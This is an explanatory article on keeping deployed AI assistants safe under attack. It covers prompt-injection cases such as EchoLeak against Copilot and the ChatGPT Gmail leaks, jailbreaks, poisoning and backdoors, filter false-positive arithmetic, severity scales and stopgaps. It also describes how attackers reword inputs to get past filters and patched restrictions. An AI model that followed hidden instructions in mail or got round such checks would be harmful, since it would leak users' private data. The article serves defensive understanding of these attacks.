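# Maintaining and patching deployed AI systems under attack

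## What has to be maintained, and what attackers do to it

Maintaining a deployed AI system means keeping it useful and reasonably safe after its release. Part of this work is the same as for any software, such as handling server failures, customer complaints and new versions. The rest is responding to people who attack the system, watch what its owners repair, and change their method. Security engineers have dealt with such opponents for decades, but they could usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them. In a system that runs on a large language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives), the fault often lies in learned behaviour that nobody wrote or can locate, so engineers can't be sure a repair will work. They need time to check it, and the attack still works during that time. Most of the hard decisions in this field involve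 how long a known weakness may stay open while engineers check the fix.

### The parts of an email assistant

One example of a hosted assistant runs on its provider's servers, reads a user's email, answers questions about it and can send messages for the user. The model weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and they determine how the model responds to any text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the provider puts before every conversation. Filters outside the model check inputs or outputs and can block them. A filter may be a fixed rule, such as a pattern of characters to look for, or a trained classifier, a smaller model that scores how suspicious a text looks. Tools are the functions the model can call, here to search the mailbox and send messages, and permissions limit what each call can access. The serving software loads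 the weights onto the machines, passes requests to them and returns the answers.

| Part | Who can change it | Rough pace | What a change can break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The model's developer; a company that rents the model usually cannot | Weeks or more, with checks | Almost any behaviour, including skills unrelated to the fix |
| System prompt | The company that runs the assistant | Minutes to edit, days or weeks to test | The quality of answers on every task |
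| Filters: fixed rules | The same company, or its security supplier | Hours | Harmless mail that happens to match the pattern |
| Filters: trained classifiers | The same company, or its security supplier | Days to weeks | Harmless mail that the previous version let through |
| Tools and permissions | The company, its customers' administrators and, within limits, the user | Minutes to switch off, much longer to redesign | Features that people rely on |
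| Serving software | Its maintainers write the patch; whoever runs the servers installs it | Hours to days | Speed, availability, the handling of long conversations |

Most of these speeds are estimates, because companies rarely publish them. The figure for classifiers comes from *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system Cisco uses to protect its customers' AI applications. Releasing a new detection model there takes several days to weeks, and text rules provide protection until then. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports the same ranking of speeds for the Gemini assistant in Gmail and Docs, but gives no times. Configuration changes allow quick "point fixes", while classifiers and the model itself need fresh data and retraining.

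### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who can try as often as the provider allows.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from malicious commands that an attacker types in directly, and lists emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers. Indirect injection is the main worry for an email assistant because the attacker needs only the victim's address, not an account or password.

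*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's mail and files. Copilot had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a rule that removed external links from answers, and a browser policy that loaded images only from approved addresses. A single email could get past all three and send confidential data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

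Other attacks target a model's perception or its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines evasion as crafting inputs to fool a trained model. Its examples come from computer vision, where altered images have led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the oncoming lane. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a system or its filters learn, for instance by getting malicious emails labelled "harmless" into a filter's training set. A model with a backdoor, or hidden trigger, behaves normally until a chosen word or pattern appears in its input. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the weights before the provider downloads them.

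Finally, attackers can break into the serving software, which requires no AI expertise. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in LMDeploy, an open-source toolkit for running language models, that let outsiders make a server fetch data from its own private network. Attackers were using it less than 13 hours after the public announcement. They exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers, within 36 hours, according to SC Media. It was the second attack on that package in five weeks. Such a gateway holds the keys to the providers' services as well as the prompts and responses, so a break-in can expose everything the assistant has handled, however well the model resists manipulation.

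### Why a repair differs from a software patch

The LiteLLM flaw was an SQL injection, a type of fault almost thirty years old in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Programmers know how to prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the text to the database separately. The database then cannot run the text as a command, whatever the attacker writes.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, warns against equating the two attacks, despite their apparent similarity. Its author, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model receives its provider's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks some of that text as commands and the rest as data. Training the model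 to favour the provider's instructions can help, as can putting markers around the email, but both only make an attack less likely to succeed. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that builders should reduce its likelihood and the damage it does.

If there is no single faulty place, a fix covers only some of the bad inputs. A filter that blocks a known phrase fails as soon as someone rewords it, and David C points out that it can be reworded endlessly. More careful repairs fail in the same way. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak the contents of a Gmail inbox. OpenAI responded by restricting what ChatGPT could do with web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, then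 found a way to leak data within the new restriction, and that OpenAI had to repair the same kind of fault again in mid-December. The magazine relies largely on Radware's account, and Radware sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them look serious. Still, the sequence of a fix, a way round it and another fix is what David C's argument would predict.

Repairs also damage things they were not meant to change. The clearest dated cases involve no attacker. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added on 16 April 2026 to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing that the line broke. After users complained, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed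 the line on 20 April. An earlier change was meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but instead discarded it at every later turn. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test missed that bug, which lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Neither change altered the model's weights. The risk is greater with trained filters because, as Swanda and colleagues note, it is hard to guarantee that a retrained classifier will treat old inputs as its predecessor did.

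Swanda and colleagues assume that attackers will find ways round each new detection engine once it is released, and that its owner must then respond quickly. Testers can show how much this matters by adjusting their attacks to the defence, as real attackers would. SecurityWeek reported that such adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. Gemini 2.0 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but a defence that engineers have tested only against last month's attacks will probably look better than it is.

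Permissions are an exception because they are ordinary software, and a change to them can block an attack however it is worded. If the assistant cannot send mail while it is handling a stranger's message, nothing written in that message can make it send any. Such restrictions also make the assistant less useful. Microsoft's repairs to Copilot reportedly included options to keep it from reading external messages in some contexts, and Reddy and Gujral observe that Copilot may then miss information the user wanted.

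### Measuring attacks and filters

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. It depends on the attacks used as well as the system, so the same assistant can score 1% against old attacks and 40% against new ones. A low rate also offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and a hundred attempts, that is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, and defenders can learn from the same failures if they log them.

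A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. A trained classifier gives each input a score, and the filter blocks inputs that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs. Swanda and colleagues stress that a working filter needs a very low false-positive rate because attacks are rare in normal traffic. Suppose a provider handles a million emails a day, of which 100 carry an attack. A filter that catches 90 of these and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% will also block about 1,000 harmless emails, so more than nine in ten of its blocks will be mistakes. Cutting the rate to 0.001% reduces the mistakes to about ten a day, but if the provider does this by raising the threshold, the filter will miss more attacks.

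### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use until the fix protects the users concerned. It has four parts:

*exposure window = time to detect + time to build + time to test + time to release*

Detection ends when someone at the provider recognises the attack. Building ends with a candidate fix, and testing ends with a decision to use it. Release ends when the fix is running for the users at risk, which can take far longer for systems without a steady connection.

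Suppose attackers send the email assistant's users 200 malicious messages an hour and 5% of the messages steal data, which makes ten thefts an hour. The provider notices after 30 hours. Its engineers write a text rule as a quick, partial stopgap and start retraining the classifier at the same time. The hours are invented, but the total time for the classifier falls within Cisco's "days to weeks".

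| Hours to | Text rule | Retrained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 30 | 30 |
| Build | 3 | 42 |
| Test | 5 | 72 |
| Release | 10 | 48 |
| Exposure window | 48 | 192 |

With the classifier alone, the attackers commit 1,920 thefts before the window closes. If the rule is added after 48 hours and stops 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded, there are 480 thefts in those first 48 hours and three an hour for the remaining 144, for a total of 912, less than half as many. That assumes the attackers carry on as before. If they take a day to reword their message so that it passes the rule, the rate returns to ten an hour and the total rises to 1,752, so the rule prevents less than a tenth of the thefts.

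Testing takes up only 5 of the rule's 48 hours in the table, so skipping it would save little time. Faster detection would save much more. For the classifier, testing is the longest step, and each hour of it allows three to ten more thefts, depending on how well the rule is still working.

This sum can seldom be done for real cases, because published dates usually run from a researcher's report and not from an attacker's first use. Radware's *ZombieAgent* dates Babo's report to 26 September 2025 and the fix to 16 December, 81 days later. The bug-reporting platform had reproduced the attack by 30 September, so confirming the fault took little of that time. Radware reported the earlier ChatGPT flaw on 18 June and heard of the fix on 3 September, 77 days later, but ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) puts the patch in early August, after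 about seven weeks. Copilot's users waited some four months. If no attacker knew of these flaws, the exposure window in the strict sense never opened, and the delays did no harm. The providers could not be sure of that at the time, and once a flaw is published they can no longer assume it. An operator who installed the LMDeploy patch a full day after the announcement would have been exposed for more than 11 hours while attackers were already at work.

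## Detecting an attack and deciding what to fix first

The email assistant's provider will rarely notice an attack the first time someone uses it. It finds out later, from its own records or from somebody outside the company. How much later depends on where it looks for warnings and how quickly its staff can pick out the real ones.

### Where warnings come from

Traffic logs record users' requests, the model's answers and its tool calls. Engineers can use them to find attacks that nobody has reported and to trace known ones. Once they know the wording of a malicious email, for example, they can search for the first copy and work out whose data it reached. But they need some idea of what to search for, because a successful injection may look like normal use in the log, with a user asking for a summary and the assistant sending a message.

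A classifier can also scan the logs after the answers have gone out. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists this retrospective search for misuse among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Since no user is waiting, the classifier can run more slowly than a live filter and examine weeks of activity on one account, which helps against someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. But it comes too late to stop the first theft, and if engineers trained it on the same examples as the live filter, it will probably miss the same attacks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a choice between allowing, monitoring and blocking a request. Monitoring records a doubtful request without refusing a user who may be honest.

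User reports can expose faults that no one tested for, but they are much less useful for detecting attacks. The victim of an injection may see nothing unusual, as in the Copilot case, and a user who has jailbroken a model has no reason to report it.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic opened one on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. A bounty attracts reports of the flaws its rules cover, from people who would rather have the reward than use the attack. Someone then has to sort the reports, which can be numerous. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, receives hundreds of submissions a month.

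Other researchers look for flaws without an invitation, as Radware did with ChatGPT. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report their findings to AI companies, even though the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave has a stake in this because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for such weaknesses. Anthropic's bounty only partly addresses the complaint, since it covers one kind of harm in one model.

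Anyone, including attackers, can read published papers and security blogs for free, as the LMDeploy announcement showed. These publications also leave out whatever criminals keep secret and describe many attacks that nobody will ever use.

All the internal sources depend on keeping records, and an email assistant's records contain private mail, including mail from people who never signed up for the assistant. Deleting records sooner reduces how much an intruder could steal from the log store, but it also limits how far back the provider can investigate. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days and learns of an attack 45 days after it began, it can't tell whose data the attacker took in the first 15 days. Storing only classifier scores protects privacy better, but engineers can't write a fix from a score. Swanda and colleagues say Cisco collects customers' prompts only when allowed, and anonymises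 personal data where applicable. When a customer's real prompts are unavailable, Cisco's engineers check new detectors on synthetic or previously captured prompts, which may not resemble what that customer's users write.

### Why most alarms are false

Because attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, just as mistaken blocks can outnumber correct ones. Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and that a classifier detects 90% of attacks, but now with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112.

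In general, if *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

*share of alarms that are real = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)*

A better detection rate hardly helps here. Even if the classifier caught every attack, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. If it still caught 90% of attacks but its false-positive rate were cut to 0.01%, about 47% of alarms would be real.

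At five minutes per alarm, checking all 10,089 would take about 840 hours, or a day's work for 105 people, so the provider needs to narrow them down. It could run a second classifier that uses more compute on the flagged requests. If that classifier had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 181 alarms would remain, and 81 of them would be real. Two classifiers seldom make independent mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. Grouping similar alarms also helps, because one reviewer can deal with a batch of near-identical malicious emails, though this is harder when attackers vary their wording.

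Swanda and colleagues select detections and near-misses for human review according to their risk, novelty and possible effect on customers. They also point out that the reviewers' error rate must be lower than the false positive rate they are measuring. For example, reviewers who mislabel 1 in 200 harmless prompts can't tell whether a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000.

The ten attacks that the classifier missed produce no alarms, and it might miss nearly every attack that uses a new method. So a week with few alarms is weak evidence that nobody is attacking.

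### How Cisco sorts reports of new attacks

Cisco's team looks for new attacks outside its own traffic, hoping to find them before they reach customers. Swanda and colleagues describe the process as it stood in 2025:

1. Every night, software collects the past day's papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, along with material from security blogs, vulnerability databases and threat-intelligence companies. Analysts can add items by hand, and Cisco's own researchers contribute their findings.
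2. The software removes duplicates, then extracts and summarises the text.
3. It scores each item against a ranked list of models, applications and attack techniques. Analysts revise the list regularly and can add temporary entries, for example for 30 or 90 days.
4. Items above a threshold score enter a queue for human review. The rest go into an archive.
5. When an analyst takes up an item, a language model drafts a report on how the attack works, the success rates its discoverers claim, the skills it requires and how to detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original, looks for harmless inputs that the proposed detection would block, and asks whether existing defences already cover the attack.
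6. The report goes into an internal library. Where the attack suits a text-matching rule, the team writes one. It also generates examples of the attack for training classifiers, and later reviews what its detectors caught and missed.

The score that decides whether an analyst sees an item is

*P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3*

*T* is the average priority of the attack techniques involved, *M* is the average priority of the affected models and applications, and *S* is the credibility of the source. The paper's formal definition of *T* also mentions the affected models, which overlaps with *M*, but its explanation of the weights describes *T* as techniques alone. *E*, for ease of implementation, combines how susceptible models are to the attack, whether a text rule could detect it, and whether data or code for reproducing it is available. It therefore reflects both how easy the work is for the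 attacker and how easy it is for Cisco. The result ranges from 0 to 5.

For example, suppose a high-priority technique (*T* = 5) against an important model (*M* = 4) is reported in a low-credibility preprint (*S* = 2) and is fairly easy to implement (*E* = 4). Then *P* = (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.67. With a fully trusted source (*S* = 5), the same attack would score 4.67.

Swanda and colleagues give arXiv papers a lower credibility score because they haven't been peer-reviewed and some are purely theoretical. There is a good case for this, since analysts who read every alarming preprint would have little time for anything else. But the formula gives credibility the same weight as the technique, and twice the weight of the target or the ease of the attack. With the other values unchanged, a medium-priority technique (*T* = 3) from a fully trusted source scores 4.0 and outranks the more dangerous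 technique in the preprint.

New techniques score even lower, because *T* defaults to the lowest score when a technique is not yet on Cisco's list. If that score is 0, the attack in the preprint drops from 3.67 to 2.0. The formula is therefore likely to delay some good warnings, especially about methods unlike anything on the list. It is unclear how many, because the paper gives neither the threshold nor a count of archived items that later proved important. Analysts can still add a missed item by hand if they hear of it some other way.

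A paper's credibility is mostly a way to guess whether its attack works. When a preprint includes its prompts, the team could find out by running them against a test copy of the assistant, probably within a day, whereas peer review can take months. A low credibility score makes more sense for papers whose attacks are hard to reproduce.

### Grading a confirmed jailbreak

Cisco's score ranks reports before anyone has checked them. Once engineers have confirmed a jailbreak, they need to know how much harm it could do, because that determines how long they can afford to spend on the fix. Anthropic published four criteria for this on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5 after a suspension that followed a US export-control order:

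- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, scores highest.
- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
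- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. A method already circulating online scores high.

Anthropic proposed the criteria while defending Fable 5 in a dispute over severity. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration, which means a low score for capability gain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote shortly before the model's return that the severity remained contested. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low grade, but outsiders with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison. That makes capability gain a better basis for argument than a developer's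 assurance that a jailbreak is "narrow".

In a later draft, Anthropic turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up the scores for the four criteria to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends and the finding is CJS-0. Assessors may never lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with another unfixed flaw.

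Grades can go out of date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A grade can also rise, for instance when someone posts a secret technique online. A provider that grades a jailbreak once and then spends three weeks testing the fix may have the wrong grade by the end.

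Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its June announcement set no deadlines for the other classes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released a similar scheme in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The scheme is too new to have a track record of sorting urgent cases from minor ones.

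A rival scale from 0DIN measures something else. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

*score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15B + 0.3R + 0.3F)*

Here *V* and *B* are the shares of tested vendors and tested models that the technique works against, *R* is the share of harmful subjects to which it can be adapted, and *F* is the average fidelity of the outputs. A technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. A technique that works perfectly on all three subjects, but only against the most capable model, scores slightly less, at 6.65, although it could be far more dangerous. The 0DIN scale suits someone who has to decide which techniques to warn the whole industry about. It is less useful to one provider's engineers, because the number of competitors with the same problem is a poor guide to the risk to their own users.

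FAR.AI compares models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These costs reflect a model's safeguards as a whole, so a team can't use them to rank two findings against the same model, but they give some idea of how many attackers could afford to try.

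None of these scales fits the email assistant well. A hidden instruction that makes it forward a user's mailbox would score little or nothing for capability gain, because it gives the attacker no new hacking expertise. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. This test is more useful for prompt injection. The provider should ask what the assistant's permissions would let the attacker reach, and how many users have those permissions switched on.

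### When an ordinary fault looks like an attack

Some warnings are not caused by an attacker. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | What went wrong | Requests affected | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
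| Routing error | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September and complete by 18 September |
| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | No share given | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The software that picks the next word sometimes dropped the most probable one | No share given | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back between 4 and 12 September |

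The routing error grew when engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic across servers. More people noticed than even the 16% figure suggests, because about 30% of Claude Code users in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same place, so some users had persistently bad service while others saw nothing wrong.

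The output corruption came from a faulty configuration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The compiler bug was in the program that translates code into instructions for those chips. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

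Users could easily have thought this was deliberate. They might have suspected tampering when foreign characters appeared in the middle of an English answer, or cost-cutting when some customers kept getting poor answers. Anthropic denied the latter, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, although the company published technical details of the compiler bug and gave the compiler's engineers code that reproduced it. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliable service had suffered.

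Comparing platforms would have helped distinguish a fault from sabotage. Amazon's and Google's cloud services also offer Claude, but neither the output corruption nor the compiler bug affected them. If someone had altered the model's weights, the damage would probably have appeared wherever those weights ran.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, more than three weeks after the routing error began. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also slowed the work. They restricted engineers'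 access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and engineers often needed those conversations to reproduce the faults.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations. It promised to run them continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. Small remnants of a fault can still go unnoticed. On 12 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported no ongoing issues. But according to the dates in the post-mortem, the routing fix did not finish reaching Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud, where the error had affected fewer than 4 requests in a million, until four days later.

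## Limiting the damage before a fix exists

After confirming an attack and grading it, the email assistant's provider may still be days or weeks from a lasting fix. Until then, its engineers have to rely on stopgaps. These make the assistant less useful to legitimate users, and the ones that stop the most attacks usually reduce its usefulness the most.

### Six stopgaps, from the cheapest to the most costly

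Blocking the attacker's account doesn't affect other users if the provider has identified the right person. It works against a jailbreak until the attacker opens a new account. Partly for this purpose, Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) links the rule to the monitoring the company hoped to use to detect successful attacks and shut them down. Blocking does much less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. The provider can refuse mail from the address that sent the malicious message, but the attacker can get another address for free.

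The next easiest measure is to close a route by which data can leave. In a note on the Copilot flaw EchoLeak, Willison (2025) points out that this kind of theft requires all three of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to get the data out. An email assistant can hardly work without the first two, but its provider can restrict the third by no longer showing links and images from outside addresses. Users will find this annoying but can live with it. The model remains open to manipulation, so a malicious email could still make it give a false summary or delete messages. Routes out are also easy to overlook, and Microsoft's rules for Copilot and OpenAI's restriction on web addresses each left one open. Data can leave even through an approved address if outsiders can hold accounts there.

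The assistant can also ask for the user's approval before it acts. If it shows the recipient and full text of each message, an attentive user will stop most thefts, but few users stay attentive. Suppose the assistant sends 50,000 messages an hour and ten of them are thefts. Then 4,999 of every 5,000 requests are routine, and people will learn to click "yes" without reading. Asking only about recipients the user has never written to might cut the requests to 2,500 an hour. Even if all ten thefts are among them, only 1 request in 250 is a theft. Approving messages also doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes.

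Removing the sending tool stops all theft through outgoing messages, without relying on users' judgement. But everyone loses the feature, including the large majority who have not been attacked, and attackers can still abuse the remaining tools.

A filter can send risky requests to an older model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. A jailbreak then gives an attacker only what the older model can do, which makes sense when the danger comes from the new model's greater skill. This does little for the email assistant, because an older model with the same access to the mailbox can leak the same mail and may be easier to trick.

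Shutting the system down stops every attack on it, but also stops all legitimate use. It can't retrieve data that attackers have already taken, and customers may move to a rival with the same weakness or a worse one. Shutdown is also only possible if the provider has the means to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports it.

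The choice between two neighbouring measures depends on what the more drastic one adds. Let *h* be the harm per hour with no stopgap, *s* the share of it that a measure prevents, and *c* what the measure costs users per hour. Moving from measure 1 to measure 2 is worthwhile if

*(s₂ − s₁)h > c₂ − c₁*

Suppose there are ten thefts an hour and each does $2,000 of damage, for a total of $20,000 an hour. Closing the exits prevents 80% of this damage and costs users $1,000 an hour in lost convenience. Removing the sending tool prevents 95% and costs users $5,000 an hour. The extra 15% is worth $3,000 an hour but costs an extra $4,000, so the provider should leave the tool on. Above about 13 thefts an hour, the provider should remove it. The provider rarely knows *h* this precisely, and in the Fable 5 case the two sides disagreed about it completely.

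### The Simplex design, and why a chatbot can't copy it

Control engineers have a more rigorous way to fall back on something simpler. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a machine's software without putting the machine at risk. A complex controller normally runs the machine and performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe when starting from any state within a known region. A monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the machine can leave that region.

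Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall and the simple controller only brakes, at a guaranteed *b* metres per second squared. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so at 20 metres per second with *b* = 5 the vehicle needs 40 metres. The monitor must hand control to the simple controller before the vehicle is that close, because the complex controller might accelerate before the next check. If checks come every tenth of a second and the vehicle can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could travel another 2 metres and reach a speed from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over control when just over 43 metres remain.

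For machines with more complicated motion, engineers look for a function *V* of the machine's state that can never rise under the simple controller. If every state with *V* ≤ 1 is safe and the simple controller takes over while *V* ≤ 1, the machine will stay safe. The monitor therefore switches to the simple controller before *V* could exceed 1.

This works even if nobody understands the complex controller, because the proof depends only on the simple controller, the monitor and the physics of the machine. The complex controller could be a neural network or a hasty upgrade full of mistakes. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the practical example of the Boeing 777, whose designers paired a sophisticated new flight controller with a secondary one that used the control laws of the older 747.

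A chatbot's provider lacks what it would need to offer the same guarantee. The vehicle's monitor measures speed and distance, and physics determines at what values they become dangerous, but no instrument measures whether a conversation is about to help a criminal. The provider has to use a classifier, which misses some attacks, and attackers can search for the ones it misses.

No simple, verified program can answer open-ended questions, either. An older language model learned its behaviour the same way as the new one and has jailbreaks of its own. A fixed refusal message is easy to verify, but it doesn't help the user. Finally, Simplex requires that the machine can still recover when the monitor steps in. A vehicle can brake, but an assistant can't take back an email once a stranger has read it. The monitor would therefore have to judge each action before the assistant takes it.

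Narrow products can get closer to a safe fallback. If the email assistant's provider loses confidence in its model, it can give users an ordinary keyword search of their mailbox that uses no model and can't send email. Engineers can test that program thoroughly, and many users would prefer it to nothing. A person can also be the fallback, such as a staff member who takes over a customer's query, but people are slow and attackers can deceive them too.

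### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic had previously kept a Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability, so Fable's safeguards had to keep the public from using those skills. Anthropic set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a larger safety margin than for any earlier launch. It reasoned that a minor jailbreak would unlock only requests within this margin, not dangerous ones.

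At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department had put the models under export control. The law firm Steptoe explains that under these rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

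Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, describe a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that Reuters had seen. Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence for any export of the models, partly because he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them.

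A senior official also complained that Anthropic did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, the administration says Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), citing Axios, reports an official's claim that the administration had earlier pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined.

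If the officials were right about the workaround, there was a good argument for acting at once, because a suspension can be reversed but an intelligence service that has used a model to break into a network keeps what it took. The government also had some reason to doubt the company's assessment of a product it had launched three days earlier. Steptoe notes that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, shared the administration's concern.

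Anthropic complied but disputed both the evidence and the principle. Its statement of 12 June said that a narrow technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company had received only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no provider can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so treating any such finding as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

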